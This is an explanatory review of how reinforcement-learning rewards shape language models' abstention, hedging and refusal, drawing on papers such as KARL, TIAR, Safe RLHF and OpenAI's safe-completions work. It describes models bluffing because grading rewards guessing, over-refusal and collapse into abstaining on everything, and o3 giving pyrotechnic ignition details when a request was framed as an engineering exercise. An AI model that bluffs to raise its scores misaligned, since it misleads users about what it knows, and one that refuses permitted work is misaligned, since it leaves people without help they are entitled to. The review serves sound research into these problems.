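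Liang and colleagues prefer the full one-point penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, which encourages bluffing on those questions even more than right-or-wrong grading does. When a model can't answer such a question, it loses a point for admitting that but no points for inventing an answer. Under this scheme, only the unanswerable training problems keep the model abstaining. When the researchers left them out, the model abstained on only 4.4% of unanswerable questions, although its accuracy on answerable ones was its highest, at 67.5%.

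### Raising the threshold

The experiments so far changed the reward for spotting defective questions. To test the answering threshold, researchers have to use only questions that have answers and vary the penalty for an error or the reward for an abstention.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles, varying the penalty for a wrong answer between runs. In each puzzle, the model had to work out which of five to seven people were knights, who always tell the truth, and which were knaves, who always lie. A correct solution earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong solution lost λ, which was 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 depending on the run.

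With no penalty, the model almost never abstained, and about 15% of its solutions were wrong. With a penalty of 1, it solved 77.5% of the puzzles, abstained on 19.5% and made very few errors. It abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on about 40% overall, and more than 99% of the solutions it gave were correct. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

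The run with a penalty of 1 fits the rule fairly well. Its rate of correct solutions was about 6.5 percentage points lower than in the run with no penalty. That drop equals a third of its abstention rate, so the model seems to have abstained mostly on puzzles where its chance of success was below the threshold of one half.

Which of these models is best depends on how much an error harms the user. Mohamadi and colleagues scored every model under every penalty. The model trained without a penalty averaged 0.837 when scored with no penalty and −2.36 when scored with a penalty of 20 points per error, which implies an error rate of 16%. The model trained with a penalty of 5 averaged 0.659 and 0.547 under the same two scoring rules, which implies an error rate of about 0.6%. The two would tie at a penalty of about 1.15 points, so the model that always answers is the better choice only below that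 penalty.

The penalty also applied to responses that ran past the limit of 4,096 tokens. They lost 1.5λ, more than a wrong solution did, and about 40% of responses were too long at the start of training, so the model may have abstained in some cases to avoid running out of space. The researchers also took the model trained with a penalty of 1 and gave it each puzzle again whenever it abstained, up to 64 times in all. It eventually solved 92.5% of the puzzles, so its abstentions often reflected a failed attempt rather than a puzzle it could not solve.

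In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the penalty for errors at 1 and varied the score for abstaining. They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, adding "I don't know" to the four original options. The results come from only about 100 test questions.

| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / abstained (%) | Qwen3-4B: right / wrong / abstained (%) |
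|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The top row fits the rule. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model gains nothing by abstaining when the threshold is 25%, and neither model abstained.

Granite's abstentions jumped from 7% to 78% when the threshold rose from 37.5% to 50%. When it rarely abstained, it answered slightly less than half of the questions correctly. If a model can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, all questions look about equally risky to it, so moving the threshold past its overall accuracy changes its behaviour on nearly all of them at once. The figures support this explanation, because between the first row and the third, Granite's correct answers fell by 34 points and its wrong answers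 by 45, close to what abstaining at random would produce.

Qwen began abstaining more gradually and more selectively. Between the first row and the last, its correct answers fell by 13 points and its wrong answers by 29. The same change in score can therefore have a small or a drastic effect, depending on how well the model judges its own answers.

### A reward can't reinforce what the model never tries

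Jha and colleagues also trained Granite on mathematics problems without multiple-choice options. With a score of −0.25 for abstaining, the threshold was 37.5%. The trained model abstained on none of the problems, although it got 34% of them wrong.

The researchers attribute this to a lack of exploration. Before training, Granite had answered "I don't know" to only 0.03% of these problems, even though the instructions invited it to. Reinforcement learning can only raise the probability of outputs that the model produces during training. With eight attempts at each problem, Granite would abstain at least once on fewer than 1 problem in 400. The scheme could therefore favour abstention on the hardest problems without changing how often Granite abstained.

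One remedy is to teach the model to abstain before reinforcement learning begins. Jha and colleagues replaced some answers in a set of training examples with "I don't know", choosing either a random 30% or the answers to questions the original model had got wrong. They then applied reinforcement learning with a score of −0.5 for abstaining.

On the mathematics problems, the random version got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. Jha and colleagues point out that it made about half as many errors as the original model. But it scored worse than the version that went straight to reinforcement learning, which got 66% right and 34% wrong. Under this scheme, that version averages 0.32 points and the random version averages −0.11. Randomly assigned abstentions teach the model to say "I don't know" without teaching it which problems to say it on.

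The second method, which used the model's actual errors, did no better on mathematics at the same score, with 21% right, 34% wrong and 44% abstentions. As the score for abstaining rose from −0.95 to 0, abstentions rose from 5% to 96%. With the same method on the medical questions, abstentions stayed between 4% and 8% as the score rose from −0.5 to 0.1. A developer can calculate the threshold from the scores, but has to measure how often the trained model abstains.

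### Stating the threshold in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold, t, in the instructions of existing evaluations. Under these instructions, the model should answer only if it is more than t confident, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake and no points for "I don't know". With that penalty, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence exceeds t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 for 0.9. For 0.75 the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3; a penalty of 2 would set the threshold at two thirds.

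Several exams already work this way, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Stating the penalty matters because no single confidence threshold for answering suits every use. One model can adapt to any threshold it is given, but when the threshold is hidden, a model that abstains often will score better under some thresholds and one that abstains rarely under others. Kalai and colleagues propose adding stated thresholds to popular tests such as SWE-bench because they expect separate hallucination tests to have little influence while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

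Existing models did not adapt well when Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty for wrong answers. They gave questions from three tests to 11 leading models from 2025, and told the models that "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. On school mathematics problems, the models hardly ever abstained, whatever the penalty. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. A model that answered every question and got 10% wrong would average −9.1 points per question, compared with 0 for never answering.

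Mohamadi and colleagues blame training that rewards any answer over none. Overconfidence could produce the same result, because a model that was certain of every answer would be right to ignore the penalty. The test doesn't count against the proposal itself, which aims to change what developers optimise for. Prompts can still make a model abstain more often. Liang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, without further training, five worked examples, one of which showed an abstention, and its abstentions on unanswerable questions rose from 9% to 59%. But it may be easier for a model to detect that a question lacks a vital number than to detect that its own answer is doubtful.

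Developers could also build a stated threshold into training. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method in which the user chooses a threshold t and abstaining earns 2t − 1. With a penalty of 1 for errors, the model's threshold is (2t − 1 + 1)/2, which is again t.

### Letting the question set the reward

Pan and colleagues wanted a method that needs no such input. They build on TruthRL, which trains models with fixed scores of +1, 0 or −1. They argue that these scores treat all questions as equally difficult, and propose a reward for abstaining that depends on how difficult each question is for the model.

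Both methods use GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and compares them with one another. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response. TIAR leaves the advantages of right and wrong answers alone and adds

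1 − 2p̂

to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers in the group that were correct.

Suppose eight responses include one right answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the right answer has an advantage of 2.12 and each abstention has 0.71. Since p̂ is 1/6, TIAR adds 0.67 to each abstention's advantage, raising it to 1.37. If five answers were right and one wrong, TIAR would lower each abstention's advantage from −0.71 to −1.37. Pan and colleagues first tried changing the reward before calculating the advantages, but this shifts the group's average. In the first example, it would cut the right answer's advantage from 2.12 to 1.54, and in their tests it lowered accuracy by 0.76 percentage points.

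This adjustment doesn't change the threshold for answering. The added term is positive when p̂ is below one half and negative when it is above, and one half is already the threshold under the fixed scheme. The fixed scheme also already treats questions differently, because the average score for answering depends on the chance of being right. TIAR only strengthens the incentives that the fixed scores already create, which might speed up learning.

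TIAR's measured benefit over the fixed scheme is small. Pan and colleagues trained on 656 factual questions and tested on 31 datasets from AbstentionBench, whose questions mostly concern missing, outdated or false information. They scored each method by F1, which falls when a model answers questions it should abstain on or abstains on questions it should answer. TIAR beat the fixed scheme on 17 of the 31 datasets. If the two methods were equally good and the datasets independent, TIAR would win at least that many about 36% of the time. Each result also comes from a single training run, and a version with the adjustment at 30% strength did much worse than either no adjustment or the full one.

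## Why can a fixed score produce too much abstention?

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model with a penalty of 20 for errors, and it abstained on every puzzle. Their model trained with a penalty of 5 scored above zero even when its errors were penalised by 20, so total abstention, which scores zero, was not the best response to the score. The training process probably caused the failure. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how this kind of failure can happen.

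### Why training stops correcting the model

Che and colleagues treat abstaining as a yes-or-no choice. The model answers with probability σ(v), where σ is the logistic function and v is a number that training adjusts. The model answers 88% of the time at v = 2 and about 0.1% of the time at v = −7.

With the usual scores of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, answering earns m = q − (1 − q) × λ on average, where q is the model's chance of being right. Training changes v in proportion to

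σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

where v₀ is the value of v in the reference policy. Inside the brackets, m pushes v up when answering pays, and the KL term pulls v back towards v₀. The product in front multiplies both. It equals 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers 0.1% of the time. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore changes very slowly, however strong the case for answering.

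The reward loses its influence because a model that rarely answers rarely receives the reward for answering. The KL penalty weakens in the same way, so it protects answers as weakly as it protects hedges. Che and colleagues show that measuring the divergence in the other direction would prevent a complete collapse.

If every question had its own v, this would do little harm. Each v would settle at v₀ + m/β, which is another form of the exponential formula. With a small β, the model would answer the questions where answering scores higher on average than abstaining, and abstain on the rest.

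### How hard questions silence easy ones

A language model uses the same parameters for all questions. Che and colleagues represent this by setting v = c₀ + c × φ, where φ is a confidence signal between 0 and 1 that varies between questions, and c₀ and c are the same for all questions. Lowering c₀ therefore reduces the model's probability of answering each question.

In their simulations, the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the other half. With λ = 4.5, the answering threshold is 0.82, so the model should answer the easy half and abstain on the hard half. Each easy answer gains 0.45 points on average and each hard one loses 3.4. If the model starts by answering 88% of both kinds, it averages about −1.3 points per question. Lowering c₀ quickly improves that average, because the model avoids larger losses on hard questions than the gains it gives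 up on easy ones. The model may therefore almost stop answering both kinds before it can learn to treat them differently.

The collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average, the questions share a bounded signal like φ, and abstaining is a discrete action. With λ = 1, answering everything in this example would earn 0.1 points on average, and the simulated model didn't collapse. With λ = 4.5 but an unbounded signal, the model recovered by about step 10,000.

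A developer who monitors only the reward could easily miss the problem. As the model stops answering, its average reward rises from −1.3 towards zero, and the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. The reward climbs quickly and then levels off, as in an ordinary learning curve. With the most informative signal that Che and colleagues simulated, the best policy would have answered 46.9% of questions and averaged 0.199 points. After 10,000 steps, the trained model answered no questions when it always took its more probable option.

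In theory, the collapse is temporary. The few remaining answers gradually shift towards easy questions, until answering earns a positive reward on average and becomes more common again. In one simulation, the average reward turned positive after about 11,500 steps, but the model took more than 30,000 steps to become more likely to answer than abstain on any question. In other simulations, the model had not recovered after ten million steps.

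### Group normalisation changes the penalty

These results assume that training uses the rewards directly or subtracts an average from them. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the effect of the penalty's size when answers are rare.

Suppose that seven of eight responses abstain and the eighth is a wrong answer. The mean reward is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8, so the wrong answer's advantage is

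(−λ + λ/8) / (λ√7/8) = −√7

or about −2.65, whatever the value of λ. If the one answer were right, its advantage would be +2.65. The average push towards answering is therefore proportional to q − (1 − q), which is positive whenever q exceeds one half. Any penalty acts like a penalty of 1. If the designer chose λ = 4.5, the threshold falls from 0.82 to 0.5.

When answers are common in a group, the chosen penalty still determines the threshold. For a question that the model gets right 70% of the time, training with λ = 4.5 makes answers rarer while they are common and more common once they are rare. Che and colleagues calculate that the answer rate settles roughly in proportion to 1/G, where G is the number of responses in a group. The group size therefore determines how often the model answers a question that it should never answer under the intended rule.

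Normalisation can also limit a collapse. In the example with easy and hard questions, the average chance of being right is 55%. Once answers to both kinds became equally rare, the average push would favour answering, even though answering every question would still lose on average under the original penalty.

### Experiments with language models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They restricted the model's first token to two options, one to answer and one to refuse, so they could read off the exact probability of answering. They mixed questions that the model usually got right with enough hard ones to make answering everything a losing policy. They did not divide by the standard deviation, so group normalisation can't explain the results.

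In all three runs, the model quickly stopped answering. On 500 easy questions held out from training, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, and to 0.00002 or less by step 8,000. When the researchers forced it to respond, it still got 94% to 97% of the answers right.

In a control experiment, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions but left the KL penalty and the random choices unchanged. The median stayed at 1.000 in all three runs, which is strong evidence that the hard questions had caused the model to abstain on the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient had a magnitude of zero and the KL gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. At the same step in the control, the reward gradient was 108.

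A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed, even though this model started out more cautious. Before training, when it had the option to abstain, it answered 51% of the questions it could answer. By step 10 it had almost stopped answering, and its probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. At the end, its median probability of answering was 1.0 but the mean was only 0.65, so it was still likely to abstain on many easy questions.

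Che and colleagues deliberately created the conditions for a collapse, so their experiments don't show how often developers would encounter one. The researchers suggest that these conditions may be common, citing a factual benchmark that scores +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. When the benchmark launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. Training on such questions would initially push the other models towards abstaining, if each one abstains whenever its confidence is below a sharp threshold. Developers could avoid this by training on easier questions.

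The proofs are also limited to a simplified system. One theorem extends the result to full responses, but only if answers and refusals depend on separate parameters. An ordinary transformer uses the same parameters for both. The experiments did use ordinary transformers, but these all came from one model family, gave short factual answers and had to choose between answering and refusing in the first token. A model that can reason before deciding whether to abstain may behave differently.

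### The abstention trap

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models on Natural Questions, a set of factual queries from search-engine users. They scored right answers +1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers only −1. With 64 questions per batch, the model soon abstained on every question. All the responses in each group then earned the same reward, so GRPO had no better response to reinforce. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

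Their starting models met Che and colleagues' main condition. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 41% of its attempted answers right and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 34%, so answering lost points on average even with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer.

Gao and colleagues attribute the excess abstention to the mix of responses within GRPO's groups. Among the groups that affected abstention, the most common kind contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, GRPO encourages abstaining whenever an abstention scores even slightly higher than a wrong answer. Early in training, these groups can outweigh the ones that contain correct answers.

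Their method, KARL, changes the reward according to whether any of the eight responses is right. If at least one is, right answers score 1, and wrong answers and abstentions score −1. If none is, abstentions score 1 and wrong answers score −1. To keep the model from abstaining too much, the first stage of training uses an ordinary right-or-wrong reward for half the questions, with errors and abstentions both scoring 0. Results on Natural Questions are below.

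| Training | Llama: right / wrong / abstained (%) | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0 |
| Fixed +1 / 0 / −1 | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

KARL produced more correct answers than the fixed scheme, but also more errors. For Llama, KARL is better only if the penalty for an error is less than 1.5 times the reward for a correct answer. For Qwen, the limit is about 0.75. The +1/0/−1 scheme makes the penalty equal to the reward, so the fixed-scheme Qwen model scored higher under it, despite abstaining on 83% of questions. A high abstention rate therefore does not prove that a model abstains too much for the scores it was given.

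KARL's reward also depends on the group size. If the model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, at least one of eight responses will be right 57% of the time. Training therefore usually penalises abstaining on that question, even though the model nearly always gets it wrong. Smaller groups contain a right answer less often, and when Gao and colleagues reduced the group size to four, Llama's abstention rate rose from 41% to 57%.

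### A tenth of a point

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately with abstention scores of −1, −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 and 0 on three sets of factual questions. Right answers always scored +1 and errors −1.

At −1, the model answered nearly every question. At −0.9, its coverage dropped abruptly on all three sets, and further increases made little consistent difference. The model answered 52% of Natural Questions, 74% of TriviaQA and 19% of PopQA at −0.5, and 51%, 73% and 20% at 0.

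The answering threshold moved much more than the coverage did. When abstaining scores −0.9, the threshold is 5%, so a model should abstain only when it has almost no chance of being right. The threshold rises to 25% at a score of −0.5 and to 50% at a score of 0.

Group normalisation can account for much of the sudden drop. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO with five responses per question. If four are wrong and one abstains, the abstention's advantage is 2, whether it scores 0.1 points more than an error or a full point more. Groups with a correct answer discourage abstention, but more weakly. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of being right on each of the four answers, and abstaining scores −0.9. The abstention's advantage is then about +0.5 on average, so training encourages it, even though answering would score higher, at −0.6 on average. In groups with one abstention, training favours abstaining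 when the chance of being right is below about 30%, instead of 5%.

This doesn't fully explain why coverage then stayed almost flat. The model may have given most questions either a very high or a very low chance of being answered correctly, in which case a wide range of thresholds would divide them the same way.

### Reporting confidence and abstaining later

As a remedy, Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. When people use the system, a simple rule withholds any answer with confidence below their chosen threshold.

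To encourage honest reports, training can use a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives the best average score to a model that reports its true chance of being right. The Brier score is an example. In the version used here, it awards

1 − (y − c)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while reporting 1 earns 0.70. In general, the average score changes with c at a rate of 2(q − c), so it always improves as c moves towards q. Even if the model reports zero confidence, training still pushes the report upwards at a rate of 2q.

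The Brier score alone can reward deliberately wrong answers more than honest attempts. An honest model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.79 points, but it could earn a full point by always giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence. Che and colleagues therefore add a separate reward for being right, and show that it should be worth more than 1 point. With a reward of 2, the honest model averages 1.39 points, while the deliberately wrong one still earns 1.

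*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025) had already combined a reward for correctness with a Brier score for stated confidence. According to Che and colleagues, the paper proves that the best policy under this combination is both accurate and calibrated. Che and colleagues add an explanation of why the stated confidence must remain continuous. When they simulated a version that gave the same score to every confidence below the threshold, training no longer corrected reports in that range, and the model performed worse.

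They also trained the two Qwen models with confidence reports. For the 1.5B model, coverage (the share of questions on which its confidence cleared the threshold) rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In the single 7B run, coverage reached 98% and accuracy 94%. The reports came from a probe, a simple predictor that uses the model's internal activations, so it is uncertain whether confidence stated in words would work as well.

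Zhang and colleagues tested a related approach that needs no confidence reward. They trained models only to answer accurately, then fitted a probe to predict which answers were right. They compared this with TruthRL by adjusting the probe's threshold until both systems answered the same share of questions. The probe-based system's error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower on average, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The average advantage came from Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, the probe-based system was slightly worse on average.

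Their comparison also suggests that abstention training mainly improves the model's answers. The original model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained. When a filter instead withheld the original model's least consistent answers, a similar share of them, 84.6%, were wrong. TruthRL still made fewer errors because it had learned to answer more questions correctly.

Deciding afterwards works only if the confidence estimates remain reliable on new questions. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate selector to judge answers from Qwen3-14B. On TriviaQA, the selector answered 30.9% of questions with an error rate of 14.5%, while a simpler confidence filter answered 20.2% with an error rate of 23.0%. When they applied the selector to another dataset without recalibrating it, it still beat the filter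 but scored worse than abstaining on every question.

### Why a rare behaviour is hard to restore

Any behaviour that has become rare returns slowly for the same reason that answers do. Suppose a developer corrects a reward model so that it favours warranted hedges, but the policy now hedges only 1% of the time. A group of eight responses has a 7.7% chance (1 − 0.99⁸) of including at least one hedge. The other 92.3% of groups contain no hedge for the corrected reward to reinforce.

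| Hedging rate | Groups of 8 with a hedge | Groups of 64 with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |

The equation for v gives a rough idea of the delay. If hedging has a constant reward advantage and there is no KL penalty, raising its rate to 50% takes about 17 times as long from 1% as from 20%, and about 155 times as long from 0.1%. Group normalisation can speed this up, because a lone hedge that scores slightly above seven equally scored plain answers gets an advantage of 2.65. But this happens only when the model samples a hedge.

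Some training methods discard groups in which every response gets the same reward and sample new ones. This increases the progress per training step, but each step requires more responses. Che and colleagues prove that the expected progress per sampled response stays the same. At a hedging rate of 1%, a developer would have to sample about 13 groups of eight responses to find one containing a hedge.

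Gao and colleagues found that training can permanently remove a behaviour. In one version of KARL, they used only the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage, and Llama stopped abstaining completely. The second stage rewarded abstentions on questions that Llama couldn't answer, but Llama never sampled an abstention, and its final abstention rate was still zero. In the standard version, half of the first-stage questions already used the reward that sometimes favours abstaining. Llama still abstained on 18% of questions after that stage, and the second stage raised this to 41%.

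## How do rewards that combine helpfulness and safety treat a refusal?

Users tend to rate refusals as unhelpful, but a refusal can also be the safest response to a request. Many developers therefore score helpfulness and safety separately. They still have to combine the two scores into one reward, and how they do so affects whether a refusal can earn a higher reward than other responses.

As an example, the table shows three possible responses to a dangerous request, each scored from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety. It combines the two scores first as a weighted sum, with weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and then as a product.

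| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

The unsafe answer scores highest under the weighted sum because its helpfulness outweighs its harm. It scores higher than the bare refusal if helpfulness has more than half the weight, and higher than the refusal with alternatives if helpfulness has more than about 73%.

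Under the product, a low score on either quality lowers the whole reward, so the refusal with alternatives gets by far the highest reward. But the unsafe answer still gets a higher reward than a bare refusal with no explanation. If the reference policy gives the unsafe answer 25% of the time, a bare refusal 75% of the time, and never offers alternatives, the exponential formula at β = 0.1 raises the share of unsafe answers to 43%. If it instead gives the unsafe answer 20% of the time, a bare refusal 60% and a refusal with alternatives 20%, training raises refusals with alternatives to 97% and cuts unsafe answers to 1.4%. Unless unsafe answers get safety scores close to zero, the product works well only if the reference policy already produces some refusals with alternatives.

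### A limit on average harm

*Safe RLHF* (2023) replaces the fixed weights with a constraint. Developers collect separate preference data for helpfulness and harmlessness, then train a reward model on the first and a cost model, which measures harm, on the second. The policy should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit d. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the quantity that training maximises as the average of

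reward − λ × (cost − d)

where the multiplier λ acts as a price on harm. At a fixed price, this ranks responses exactly as a weighted sum does. If cost is 1 minus the safety score, a price of 0.25 gives the same ranking as weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The refusal with alternatives beats the unsafe answer once the price exceeds 0.375, and the bare refusal does so once it exceeds 1.

Safe RLHF adjusts the price during training, so the designer chooses an acceptable level of harm instead of a weight. Ji and colleagues, who trained models on images and text in a similar way, use the rule

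log(new λ) = log(old λ) + α × λ × J

where α is a step size and J is the expected cost, which they estimate from a moving average of the cost model's output. The price rises while J is positive and falls when J is negative. Ji and colleagues also divide the combined training signal by 1 + λ, so helpfulness has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and harm has a weight of λ/(1 + λ).

In the example, a cost multiplier that starts at 0.25 makes unsafe answers more common, which pushes the average cost above the limit. The multiplier then rises until refusals earn more reward than unsafe answers. It needs to rise much less if the policy can offer safe alternatives than if it can only give bare refusals. A high multiplier also makes training less sensitive to the quality of a refusal. The two refusals differ by 0.5 in helpfulness, which contributes 0.4 to the gap between their rewards when the multiplier is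 0.25 but only 0.05 when it is 9.

The limit applies to the average cost, so it permits some unsafe responses. With d = 0.04, the policy could give the unsafe answer (cost 0.8) 5% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF also offers no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), later variants replace the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee or a constraint on the whole distribution of costs.

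*BeaverTails* (2023) reports that this kind of training lowered the harm scores of responses from the language model Alpaca-7B and raised their helpfulness scores. Learned models gave both scores, so the result shows that a policy can improve on both at once, but not that people would agree with those scores or that refusals became more helpful.

### OpenAI's safe completions

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that OpenAI's earlier models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either comply fully or refuse. This made small differences in wording matter too much. For example, o3 gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request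 for the same information.

Safe-completions training judges the response instead of the request. For each prompt that raises a safety issue, the reward is

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each between 0 and 1. A response that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy gets s = 1, a severe violation gets 0, and a borderline one falls in between. A response can earn a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal clearly and suggesting useful alternatives. A bare refusal does neither, so it earns little even though it is perfectly safe.

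Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI fine-tunes the model on examples of three kinds of response: full answers to harmless questions, general guidance where the policy restricts detail, and, in all other cases, refusals that give a reason and offer alternatives. The worked example suggests why this stage matters, since multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores can reinforce helpful refusals only if the model already produces some.

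Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completions training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways, and also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. In the controlled pair, safe-completions training made responses to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Among safe responses to malicious requests, average helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale.

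That scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and safety advice 2, so the rise suggests that more informative refusals replaced many bare ones. But Yuan and colleagues report average helpfulness, not refusal rates, so the size of the change is uncertain. Any method that replaces bare refusals with advice also scores somewhat higher on this scale by design.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy then compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

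| Comparison | Safe responses, refusal training | Safe responses, safe completions | Refusal training more helpful | Safe completions more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The helpfulness results partly reflect the usual dislike of refusals, but the safety ratings show that the extra help did not increase harm overall. The remaining unsafe responses also tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

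The controlled models became slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think the failures were less severe. The reward could encourage such failures, because multiplying helpfulness by safety doesn't strictly enforce the policy. An answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.7 earns 0.63, slightly more than the 0.60 for a completely safe refusal with alternatives. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores, because the fine-tuning examples changed along with the reward and no model was trained on a weighted sum of the same scores.

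### Separate rewards for reasoning and answers

Developers can also reward helpfulness and safety on separate prompts, so that the two don't trade off within a single response. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, train on both harmful and harmless prompts, including the harmless ones partly to stop the model from refusing everything. On harmless prompts, a reward model and an AI judge score helpfulness, so an unnecessary refusal should earn little. On harmful prompts, the reward for the final answer depends only on its safety, so a bare refusal scores about as well as a refusal that offers alternatives. This method requires training prompts labelled as harmful or harmless.

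The competing rewards in the paper's title are one for the model's written reasoning and one for its final answer. Kim and Kumar found that safety-trained models seldom consider harmful interpretations of a prompt in their reasoning, and suspected that this makes it hard for the models to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that look similar. On harmful prompts, they therefore rewarded both harmful reasoning, up to a cap, and a safe answer.

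Kim and Kumar first added the reasoning reward and the safety reward together, which worked badly. The answers soon became about as safe as they could be, so differences in reward came mainly from the reasoning. The reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, where the answers also became less helpful. Kim and Kumar then skipped updates on responses whose answers already had the maximum safety score, but this made the reasoning less harmful, the opposite of what they wanted. Training became stable when they applied the reasoning reward only to the reasoning and the safety reward only to the answer, and normalised each separately.

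They used this method to train SEAR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The figures below combine resistance to attacks with willingness to answer harmless prompts that look dangerous.

| Training on harmful prompts | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Reward for a safe answer only | 0.892 |
| Sum of both rewards | 0.910 |
| Each reward applied to its own text | 0.930 |

The combined score is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared rates. It is slightly higher for models with unbalanced rates, since rates of 100% and 80% give 0.906 while two rates of 90% give 0.900. A model that resisted every attack by refusing every prompt would still score 0.71. Each figure comes from one model, made by averaging the parameters from four training runs, so it's hard to tell how reliable the differences are.

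SEAR's safety score covers only the final answer. A user who could read the reasoning might find harmful content there even when the answer was a refusal.

### Buying back a missed criterion

Rubrics extend the weighted sum to many criteria, each worth a fixed number of points. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has ten criteria worth one point each, and one of them is to tell the user to call an ambulance. A response that omits this advice but meets the other nine criteria earns nine points. A response that gives the advice and meets four others earns five. Even if the advice were worth four points, the first response would still score higher, by nine points to eight.

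*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes most of the damage in its medical experiments to this kind of compensation, because easy criteria add as much to a sum as hard ones. Reweighting the criteria didn't solve the problem. The resulting model scored 25.3 on the physicians' separate criteria, no better than the model given ordinary rubric training.

The paper's remedy, from September 2026, sorts the criteria into two to five all-or-nothing groups. A group's score is thus the product of its criteria's scores, each 0 or 1. If the criteria are independent, the value of becoming more likely to meet one of them is

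(the group's share of the total weight) × (the chance of meeting all the others in the group)

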